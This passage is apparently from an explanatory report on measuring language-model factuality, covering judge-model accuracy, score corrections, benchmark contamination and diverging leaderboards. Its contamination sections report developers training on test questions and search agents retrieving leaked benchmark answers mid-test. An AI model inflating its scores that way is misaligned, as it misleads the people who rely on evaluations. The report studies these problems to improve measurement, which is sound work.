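Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw agreement with people, but it accepted 85% of the ungrounded replies. A judge that accepted every reply would have agreed with people 78.8% of the time, more often than either of the new judges. Cheng and colleagues sensibly ignored raw agreement and chose the judges that did best on grounded and ungrounded replies together. The new judges are better by that standard, but their kappa of about 0.3 is low, and it may be slightly inflated because Google picked the best of about a dozen combinations of model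 and prompt on these same 320 replies.

The table also supports the earlier suspicion that the new judges are stricter. People gave this set of replies a score of 79%. On average, the three old judges would have given it 86% and the two new ones 70%, so the two panels erred by similar amounts in opposite directions.

For FACTS Multimodal, the judge flagged 78% of the replies in which people found a contradiction, but people disagreed with 37% of its flags. It accepted only 64% of the replies that people thought covered the essential facts. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the judges for Parametric and Search.

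Those two graders are probably much more accurate, since they compare short answers with reference answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) had two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 400 short answers in this way. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.95, and Gemini agreed with them at 0.97 and 0.93 and showed no sign of favouring its own answers. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators given verified answers and supporting evidence reached a kappa of at least 0.94 for each of 17 models. Judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also agreed with each other on such answers, giving the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 replies in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026).

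### When people disagree with the judge and lose

A developer can also check an automated grader against people and conclude that the people were wrong. OpenAI measures errors in ChatGPT's replies with a grader model that has web access, extracts the factual claims and looks for mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people independently assessed the extracted claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, and concluded that this justified using it.

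That is plausible, because a model can open a dozen pages for each claim, while a person paid to check hundreds of claims may settle for the first search result. If so, the 75% agreement rate understates the grader's accuracy. Suppose the grader and the people disagree on 250 of 1,000 claims, and a review finds the grader right on 200 of them. If both are right about the other 750, the grader's accuracy is 95% and the people's is 80%.

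But such a review leaves those 750 claims unchecked, and if both sides were wrong about 50 of them, the grader's accuracy would drop to 90%. The people also saw only claims that the grader had extracted, so they could not catch false statements it had missed. OpenAI does not mention whether the reviewers knew which verdict was the grader's. Knowing this could have swayed them, as it may have in the study by Atasoy and colleagues.

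The 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that the grader marked 4.5% of claims as incorrect for GPT-5 with reasoning, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. If people checked a random sample of such claims, the ones the grader marked incorrect could explain at most about half of the 25% disagreement. The rest would be claims that the grader accepted and people called false, which hardly fits a grader that finds more errors than people do. The sample may have contained many more suspicious claims than usual, but then the agreement on ordinary claims could be quite different from 75%.

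Reviewers do not always side with automatic methods over human labels. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project called TRUE, whose researchers examined 80 cases where its three best automatic methods all disagreed with the human labels. The labels were wrong in 35 of them, a high error rate for labels meant to serve as the standard, but in these cases they were still right more often than the three methods.

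As with reference answers, a fair review would be blind and include some undisputed claims. It should also lead to corrected labels. If OpenAI is right that its grader is more accurate than the people who checked it, using those people's original labels to correct the grader's scores would make the scores worse.

### Planting known errors

Researchers who insert errors themselves don't need to rely on people to find them. Gharsallah and colleagues began with 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a paragraph-long answer, typically from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer without changing its meaning. Software then picked out the names, quantities and descriptions in the paraphrase and dropped any that already appeared in the question. A model ranked the remaining details by importance, and the researchers divided most of them into four groups, each with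 a mixture of major and minor details.

The model then falsified one group at a time, keeping the earlier changes, to produce five versions of each answer and 500 in all. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second changes the year to 1781, the third turns the federal holiday into "an unofficial event", and the fourth has the colonies free themselves from Spanish rule. The worst version keeps about a fifth of the original facts.

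The judges saw the correct answer and scored each version, and their scores should have fallen as the errors increased. Kendall's tau measures how consistently the scores fell. Five versions of an answer form ten pairs. Tau is the number of pairs in which the version with more errors scores higher, minus the number in which it scores lower, divided by ten. A perfect judge gets −1, and one that reverses a single pair gets −0.8. Ties also move tau toward zero.

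| Method | Underlying model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | Prometheus 2 (7B) | −0.70 |
| Direct judge | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | −0.72 |
| Direct judge | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | −0.76 |
| Direct judge | Gemma 3 (4B) | −0.79 |
| Direct judge | Phi-4 (14B) | −0.81 |
| Direct judge | Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.86 |
| Splits answer into claims | GPT-4o mini | −0.95 |
| Splits answer into claims | Gemma 3 (12B) | −0.96 |
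| Splits answer into claims | Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.94 |

The direct judges scored each answer as a whole. The other three methods split each answer into atomic claims and compared these one by one with the correct answer, and all three did better than every direct judge. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the method's design matters more than the model's size.

The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both groups, and it improved from −0.86 as a direct judge to −0.94 with claim-splitting. But the claim-splitting version also used a second model that specialises in deciding whether one text supports another. The direct judges were all small or fairly old, and the experiments date from 2025, so we can't tell from the results how a current frontier model would do. The test also favours methods that count correct claims, because when a fifth of the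 facts disappear at each step, a score based on the share of correct claims falls almost automatically. A direct judge might reasonably give the lowest mark to an answer with one disastrous error and have no lower mark left for the next version.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) gave all the main methods the same three small language models, and their claim-splitting method scored highest on three of four benchmarks. That method also used a specialised model to check the claims. Tamber and colleagues found the opposite with larger models. Averaged over four sets of human-labelled summaries, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 73.0% when it checked claims one at a time and 76.6% or 77.4% when it judged whole summaries, depending on the prompt. Llama 3.3 was also slightly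 better with whole summaries. Splitting probably helps a weak judge keep track of details but helps a strong one less, since a strong judge may lose context when it sees each claim alone.

The planted errors may also differ from real ones. A model wrote them, and Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier team insisted on human-written errors because models' errors were systematically different. To check, Gharsallah's team asked an expert to write alternative versions for 20 of the questions and showed both sets, unlabelled, to two evaluators, who could prefer either version, accept both or reject both. Most comparisons of altered answers ended in a tie, and the model's versions did slightly better overall.

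But the two evaluators chose the same option in only 41 of 80 comparisons. Given how often each of them accepted both versions, chance alone would have produced about 36 matches, so kappa was just 0.113. The check therefore provides little assurance that the planted errors were good, though it doesn't show that they were bad, since two people with no real preference would also disagree a lot. Some of the changes also left the main point of an answer intact, and a judge that ignored those would lose marks unfairly.

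An automatic metric that catches planted errors may still be open to manipulation, because wording that adds no facts can raise the scores some metrics give. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test for this, and they recommend that future versions include harmless changes, which should not affect the score.

### Correcting the score

Even a judge that almost always agrees with people can rank models incorrectly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers, a model's score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The gap between two models can therefore be off by as much as 2(1 − r). At 97% agreement, that is six percentage points, which is larger than the lead of most top-ranked models.

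If the judge's error rates are known, its errors can be removed from the score. In the earlier formula for the observed score, t is the share of a model's answers that are true, and s and f are the shares of true and false answers that the judge accepts. Solving it for t gives

t = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

In the earlier example, model A was more truthful than model B but scored lower, because the judge accepted 20% of B's false answers and only 10% of A's. The formula restores the correct order by changing A's score to (0.695 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 70% and B's to (0.710 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 68%.

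*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. It recommends having people grade a sample of answers, using those grades to estimate s and f, and reporting the corrected score with an interval.

The sample has to include answers from every model on the leaderboard. If the operator had measured f on A's answers alone and used 10% for both models, B's corrected score would have been 71.8%, and B would still have won. Pooling the two samples and using 15% for both would also have left B ahead, with 70.0% to A's 68.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that an operator can reuse one human-labelled sample across models only if the judge treats all of them alike. That is in doubt when a judge may favour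 models from its own family or mark down long answers.

FACTS Grounding's two current judges accepted an average of 42% of the ungrounded replies and 78% of the grounded ones in Google's sample of 320. At those rates, a model whose every reply was ungrounded would still score 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, and correcting that score for the judges' errors gives an impossible −16% of replies grounded. Part of the explanation may be that FACTS also fails replies that don't address the request, which this calculation ignores. It is also quite possible that the judges treat o3's replies differently from those in the sample.

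Estimating s and f adds uncertainty, because a sample of a few hundred answers gives only rough values. If the judge grades n answers and people grade m₁ true and m₀ false ones, and o is the observed score, then approximately

variance of t = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the human-labelled sample. Dividing by (s − f)² enlarges all three. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from each model and people grade 200. The correction widens Model A's 95% interval from ±2.9 points to ±5.2, and B's corrected interval is ±6.5. The corrected scores are in the right order, but the intervals are too wide to establish a two-point lead. Establishing it would take about 2,200 human-graded answers from each model, even if the judge graded an unlimited number.

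Correcting a score for the judge's errors gives a wider but more reliable interval. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias for all six models they examined but left intervals of roughly ±9 to ±13 points.

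If the judge is poor, the correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the human grades. A condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge equally good with true and false answers must be right about 85% of the time before the correction is worth using. FaithJudge falls just short, at 84% on its difficult summaries. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Arena's votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

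Researchers have begun to use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The published intervals allow for the uncertainty in those rates, but they assume that the rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs. A truthfulness leaderboard would need a similar assumption across its questions. For example, if a judge is good at geography and bad at law, its average error rates will be wrong for a model that makes most of its mistakes in law.

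### How many human labels a judge can save

People could grade the answers themselves, so the value of a corrected judge depends on how much grading it saves them. To detect the two-point gap between A and B without a judge, people would have to grade about 4,100 answers from each model. The formula above reduces this to 2,200. A more efficient method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over all answers and adds the average difference between the human and machine grades in the sample. At its best setting, which gives less weight to a less accurate judge, it would need about 1,400. Lee and colleagues show that this method gives wrong estimates if the proportion of true answers in the sample differs from that in the full test, whereas the older formula does not.

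Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such method can save. It applies under these conditions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a verdict of the same kind.
- People grade a random sample of the answers, and the method has no systematic error.
- The judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model being judged is right.

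The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. A test that would need 1,000 human-graded answers without the judge still needs at least 500, however many the judge grades. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With the judge's help, each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, and under these conditions ρ² can't exceed one half.

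Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. If the judge rejects all 100 false answers but also rejects 100 true ones, ρ² is 0.44 and using the judge saves 44% of the human labels. If it accepts every answer, it saves no labels because its verdicts don't distinguish true answers from false ones.

The judges of FACTS Grounding meet the last condition on Google's sample. They agreed with people on 76% and 72% of replies, and people found 79% of the replies grounded. Based on the counts in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash would save only about 9% of the human labels and GPT-5 about 12%. These estimates are rough because the sample has 68 ungrounded replies, but both are far below half.

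The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, such as when the judge can compare the reply with a verified short answer. In the example of A and B, the judge is right more than 90% of the time and the models about 70%, so the judge can save well over half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit rises from two to four when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Sampling separately from different groups of questions might save a little more, though in their experiments it seldom helped much with frontier models.

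They tested the limit on MMLU and on a set of chatbot comparisons, using the leading models of 2024 as judges. The best possible gain was usually below a factor of two, often far below. The exceptions came when a strong model judged a much weaker one, such as Llama 2 7B, but people rarely need that comparison.

The judges available for a newly released frontier model are older models, rivals of similar ability or the model itself. Without a reference answer, they may well be no better at recognising a false claim than the new model is at avoiding one. This becomes more likely as models improve. On a test where models with web search are right 98% of the time, even a judge that agrees with people on 97% of answers is less accurate than the models it grades. An operator who wants to separate two such models will still have to pay people to grade nearly as many answers as without the judge,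 or at best half as many.

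## When models have already seen the test

Accurate grading can't show whether a model learned the answers from the test itself. If it did, its score is a poor guide to how well it answers other questions. Cheating is harder to define on a test of factual knowledge than on a mathematics test, because the model is supposed to remember facts but work out the answers to mathematics problems.

### What counts as contamination

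The questions in a factuality test are a sample of what a model might be asked. Hardly anyone needs a model to name the Dutch player who scored against Argentina, but SimpleQA includes such questions because the share a model gets right should indicate how many other obscure facts it knows. It therefore makes sense to count exposure to the test as contamination if it raises a model's accuracy on the test more than on comparable questions outside it.

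If a SimpleQA question asks about a match, a model that has read the Wikipedia article about it is not contaminated, because a model that reads Wikipedia learns about thousands of other matches in the same way. It would be contamination if the developer picked out the pages behind SimpleQA's questions and repeated them many times in training. The model's score would then rise much more than its general knowledge, even though it had never seen a question. Training a model this way would be easy because OpenAI published the sources. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that, besides Wikipedia, they include the fan encyclopedia site Fandom for 410 questions.

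If a model has read a published question with its answer, it has learned a true fact, but only because the fact was on the test. A model that knows half of all facts of the kind SimpleQA Verified tests, and has also memorised the answers to 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions, will score 60% (200 plus half of the other 800), but its accuracy on new questions will still be 50%.

The hardest case is a model trained on questions written in the same style. This training can't teach it facts such as who scored for the Netherlands, but it can teach it how specific an answer should be and when guessing is worthwhile. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines training on reworded copies of benchmark questions. According to a later summary of the work, *soft contamination*, such training in realistic conditions raised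 scores by 13 to 19 points on questions from the same benchmark that the model had never seen. The gain usually didn't extend to related benchmarks. Whether this is contamination depends on what the score is meant to represent. The score fairly measures how the model handles more questions of that type, but it overstates how well the model will do on questions that users phrase in their own way.

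*ConStat* (2024) builds a similar distinction into a statistical test. The test separates three kinds of score inflation, according to whether the inflation disappears on reworded questions, on new questions of the same kind, or on other benchmarks of the same ability.

### How researchers look for it

Test questions can enter training data by accident or on purpose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: copies of a benchmark's files; blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions; training sets with similar questions and answers; and deliberate inclusion to raise a score.

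A developer can search its own training data for test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), comparing the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on the questions that showed no overlap with the training data. For a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions were potentially contaminated, but removing them hardly changed most scores. Developers still use searches like this, which typically look for runs of identical words. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they miss reworded copies. In the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, they found close equivalents of 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

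Watching the scores during training doesn't help much either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the model's developers trained it on paraphrased test questions by mistake. They had meant to use only the training portions of 25 public benchmarks, but some benchmarks publish their test questions under the label "train" or "validation". Four tests got in this way, including TruthfulQA and a set of hard science questions called GPQA. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but gradually and by no more than its scores on some other tests, so the developers noticed nothing unusual. They now check every dataset against a list of permitted portions, which should prevent a repeat. They also screen for overlapping words, which would probably have missed the paraphrases.

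Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they have to infer contamination from its behaviour. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A model could have learned the right answer from an encyclopedia, but the exact wording of a wrong option is unlikely to appear outside the test. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Deng and colleagues found that some commercial models could supply the missing option. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, puts the success rate on MMLU at 52 to 57%. Those models are long out of date, and the method doesn't work for SimpleQA, which has no wrong options. SimpleQA's mistaken reference answers could be used instead, because a model that repeats an error found nowhere else on the web has probably seen the answer key.

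*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes another method, which measures whether a model's confidence rises or falls when it is shown other questions from the same dataset. Examples usually help with unfamiliar material but tend to interfere with memorised text. Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 100% for contamination on the training portion of a set of school mathematics problems and only 27% on the test portion. One would expect this result if Alibaba had trained the model on the training portion and removed the test portion from its data. Most models' scores were less clear-cut, and a fairly high score could mean either that some questions had leaked or that the developer had trained on similar ones.

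Contamination can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when researchers added three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks to a small model's training data, its average score rose from 42.5% to 53.3%. Yet a review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found no consistently reliable detection method. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the test.

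### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, asks about common misconceptions and was for years the best-known test of truthfulness. Its questions have been public for so long that they could have entered a newer model's training data from many sources. Roig cites earlier research that found signs of contamination, and the German and English model shows how a developer can train on the test without intending to.

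Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six superficial features of the answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version. The classifier could often tell the correct answer from the incorrect one without any knowledge of the subject. A model that has practised on TruthfulQA, or on similar questions, could learn the same patterns, so a high score on the multiple-choice version is now poor evidence of truthfulness. Namjoo and colleagues released a new version without the most revealing pairs of answers, on which the classifier does little better than chance.

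The evidence about SimpleQA is thinner. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave 13 models the beginning of each question and asked them to complete it word for word. Given the first 80% of each question, twelve of the models completed between 10% and 23% of the questions correctly, and a large Qwen3 model released in July 2025 completed 38%. Given only the first 60%, the Qwen3 model completed 10% and the others no more than about 3%.

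That looks suspicious, but the model was also several times larger than any of the others, and larger models are better at guessing how a sentence ends. Completing a question also doesn't prove that the model has seen the answer. For comparison, a Qwen2.5 mathematics model reconstructed 54.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*. When given the first 60% of each SimpleQA question, the same model completed under 1% of them. The large Qwen3 model's SimpleQA result is a reason to investigate further, but it is much weaker than the evidence in mathematics.

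Epoch AI has separately said it suspects another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, of contamination on SimpleQA Verified. No comparable evidence has emerged about the models at the top of that ranking, but this is only mildly reassuring because SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024.

### Finding the answers during the test

A model that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it, even if it hasn't memorised them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for this in three search agents made by Perplexity. They logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of the pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. On SimpleQA, this happened for 43 to 52 of the 4,326 questions, or about 1%.

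Two of the agents answered all of their contaminated SimpleQA questions correctly, about 7 points better than they did on the rest. For the agent with 52 such questions, that gain amounts to fewer than four correct answers, or less than 0.1 points on its overall score. The leaked questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Across the three benchmarks they studied, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15 points. On SimpleQA, a drop of that size would change an agent's overall score by less than 0.2 points.

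The count is a minimum, because it misses copies on other sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in this study, but they could have found the answers elsewhere. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, SimpleQA scores fell. That might mean newer pages contained leaked answers, or only that some were useful sources.

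Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used a finer classification, with a different method of detection for each level:

- **The benchmark appears in the search results.** Software checked the addresses of the results for names of benchmarks and for sites that host datasets or exam questions.
- **The agent finds the question.** Software looked for the longest run of text that the question and the retrieved page had in common, and divided it by the length of the question.
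- **The agent finds the answer.** A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether the page gave direct evidence for the reference answer. On one test it caught 83% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed 95% of the cases it flagged.

Most of their experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The published counts give these results:

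| Test | Benchmark in search results | Question found, but no answer | Answer found | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 5.5% | 24.3% | 87.3% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (medical) | 29.8% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| MedQA | 31.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 48.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
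| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 0% | 0.9% | 40.6% | 73.9% |

Only finding the answer clearly helped. When a benchmark appeared in the search results, the agent did better on four of the tests and worse on the other two. When it found the question without the answer, it often did worse than usual. But on MedQA, the share of correct provisional answers jumped from 8% just before the agent found a leaked answer to 90% just afterwards. (The jump is somewhat exaggerated because Wang and colleagues counted steps with no provisional answer as wrong.)

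Wang and colleagues say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap on the medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions for which no benchmark appeared in the search results. This is weak evidence, because the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions. Without those three questions, its score would have been 23.3%. The effect on MedMCQA is better established, since the agent found leaked answers to 507 questions. If it would otherwise have done as well on those as on the rest, the leaks added about 2.4 points. They may have added more, because an agent searches longer on hard questions and is therefore more likely to come across the answer.

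Frequent leakage doesn't always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 of the 100 right with search and 97 without.

These levels don't transfer directly to a test of factuality. Wang and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent finds the article a question came from, but in FACTS Search, finding the right Wikipedia page is the whole task. Only pages that exist because of the test, such as copies of the dataset or discussions of its questions, should count as contamination there.

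Developers can check for such pages themselves. Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches, after an improved detector flagged 11 answers from a team of agents. The company blocked the leaking pages and reran the questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Only a company with the full record of its agents' searches could have made this correction. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish these records or test every agent on the same closed collection of documents. Han and colleagues warn that publishing search records can spread the answers.

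### Searching or confirming

A search test can also give misleading results without any leak, if the models already know the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp with their search tools switched off. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Some of these correct answers could come from memory of the published test, and some from ordinary knowledge combined with lucky guesses. Ordinary knowledge isn't contamination by the definition above, but it is still a problem for a test meant to measure searching.

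The researchers then found that more than half of the models' search queries were based on names or ideas the models had come up with themselves, not on anything they had retrieved. When a model retrieved a document that supported the correct answer, it used that document within the next three steps less than a third of the time. Both findings fit the researchers' view that the models guess first and then search for confirmation.

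A further experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers gave the models a closed collection of documents, with everything that supported the correct answers removed. The average share of questions answered correctly in four attempts fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that the models depend on confirmation. But the remaining documents included some chosen to look relevant, which may have misled the models. It is also sensible for a model to drop an answer when it can't find support for it, even though this lowers its score.

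For the new benchmark, people wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. No model got more than 2% right without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 31% and 30% of the questions. The same three models ranked highest on both tests, but DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. A leaderboard that tests search with old facts will therefore favour models that already know a lot. FACTS Search leaves out questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, but a model that knows more than that will still have an advantage.

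### Keeping the questions secret

The simplest defence is to keep some of the questions private. Scale Labs ranks models on unpublished MASK examples, Artificial Analysis originally published only 600 of its 6,000 questions, and Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, holds the private questions for FACTS. This keeps the reference answers hidden and leaves no copies on the web for a search agent to find. The questions themselves are less secret, because whoever runs the test usually has to send them to the developer's servers.

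A private split makes it harder for developers to cheat, but also for anyone else to check whether the answers are right. Haas and colleagues could remove SimpleQA's repetitive and disputed questions only because OpenAI had published them all. If SimpleQA had been private, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's own estimate of its error rate.

Publishing a random sample of the questions is a reasonable compromise. If outsiders checked 600 published questions and found 18 wrong answers in the answer key, they could estimate that between about 2% and 5% of the whole key was wrong. They could also compare each model's scores on the public and private questions, since a model that had memorised the public ones should do better on them. With 600 public and 5,400 private questions, and a model that gets about half of them right, a gap of less than four points could be due to chance. Artificial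 Analysis has since dropped its 600 published questions from the test, which removes the questions most likely to leak but also the ones that outsiders could check.

### Writing new questions

Another defence is to replace the questions regularly. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) automates this for several kinds of test, including one for hallucination. A language model writes questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, and software discards any answer that the article doesn't seem to support. Correct answers and abstentions both count in a model's favour.

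Deniz and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with one from a fixed leaderboard that combines SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and an older trivia test. The top four models kept their places, but models moved 3.5 places on average, and the largest move was 9 places. About 22% of model pairs changed order.

Contamination does not explain all of this. Deniz and colleagues generated the test three times, and their published stability score implies that roughly 13% of pairs of models changed order between versions. More than half of the disagreement with the fixed leaderboard could therefore be ordinary variation between sets of questions. The scores were also close together. Gemma 4 31B fell from fifth to fourteenth, although its score of 89.1% was less than two points below that of the models in fourth place. Rankings also differ because the tests measure different things. The new ranking agreed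 fairly well with SimpleQA's (a Kendall's tau of 0.70) but only weakly with TruthfulQA's (0.29).

New questions also need new reference answers, which can be wrong. Deniz and colleagues had people check samples of their safety questions but relied on software for the hallucination questions. Thirteen of the fourteen main models score between 85% and 93%, so even a few per cent of wrong reference answers could affect the order. The LiveBrowseComp team was more careful and had at least three people verify every question, but repeating that every few months is expensive. The team also put its questions on Hugging Face, so future models may well find them there.

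### Inventing the facts

Roig's solution, RIKER, is to invent the facts as well. Software fills a database with imaginary people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Questions might cover the monthly rent in a particular lease or how many leases a landlord has. The reference answers come from the database, so they are certain to match the invented facts, and a program can grade the replies without a model judge. A new random seed produces a new set of documents. When Roig tested four models on four such sets, the ranking stayed the same and the best models' accuracy varied by less than 2%.

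Using invented facts in a test also makes fabrication easy to detect. Some of the questions are about people who don't appear in any of the documents, so any specific answer must be made up. With the shortest set of documents, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91.4% of the single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 40.9% of the unanswerable questions. GLM-4.5 answered 93.6% of the single-document questions correctly and made up no answers to the unanswerable ones.

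RIKER measures grounding, though, not factuality. No model can know the rent on an imaginary flat without reading the lease, so the test doesn't show what a model knows about medicine or history. Roig acknowledges that success on RIKER doesn't guarantee success on real documents, but argues that a system that fails on invented documents will fail on real ones too. That is plausible for simple questions about a single lease, but less certain for a system that a company has adapted to its own paperwork. Such a system might struggle with RIKER's templates and still read the company's contracts well. Developers could also still train for the test, since the same software would give them any number of imaginary leases to practise on.

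## Why leaderboards rank the same models differently

In late 2025, AA-Omniscience and FACTS ranked the same models in quite different orders. Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience on November 16, and Google DeepMind announced the FACTS results on December 9. The table shows five models that appear on both. The Gemini 3 Pro results on AA-Omniscience come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and some other entries are calculated from published figures.

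| | FACTS Score | FACTS Parametric, correct | FACTS Parametric, correct minus wrong | AA-Omniscience, correct | Omniscience Index | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76% | 54 | 53% | 13 | about 85% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 56% | 25 | 39% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 59% | 25 | 39% | just above 0 | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 43% | −2 | – | between 0 and 4.8 | – |
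| Claude 4.1 Opus | 46.5 | 33% | −4 | 36% | 4.8 | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads on both headline scores, but the other four models rank in reverse order on the two. The hallucination rate, here meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, adds to the conflict. Among the four models with a known rate, Gemini 3 Pro, the FACTS leader, has the highest and Claude 4.1 Opus the lowest.

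Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The five models' ranks differ by 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, so the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 1 − 120/120, or zero. With only five models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.9, so ρ describes these five models but is very weak evidence about models in general.

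Leaderboards disagreed again in 2026. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Jackson and colleagues' index with a score of 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. In July, Arena reported that OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual than Anthropic's and that Gemini seemed to be getting less factual over time. Scores for OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed flat as factuality received more weight, while scores for Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed flat.

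Some leaderboards appear to conflict only because their results come from different dates. When AA-Omniscience launched, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates were all Anthropic's. By April 2026, the lowest three were MiMo-V2.5-Pro and two versions of Grok 4.20. On version 1.1, launched that October, Artificial Analysis lists two Gemini 4 models with the lowest rates, less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 85%. Comparing one leaderboard's November results with another's July results would mix changes over time with real disagreement.

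### Penalties and questions

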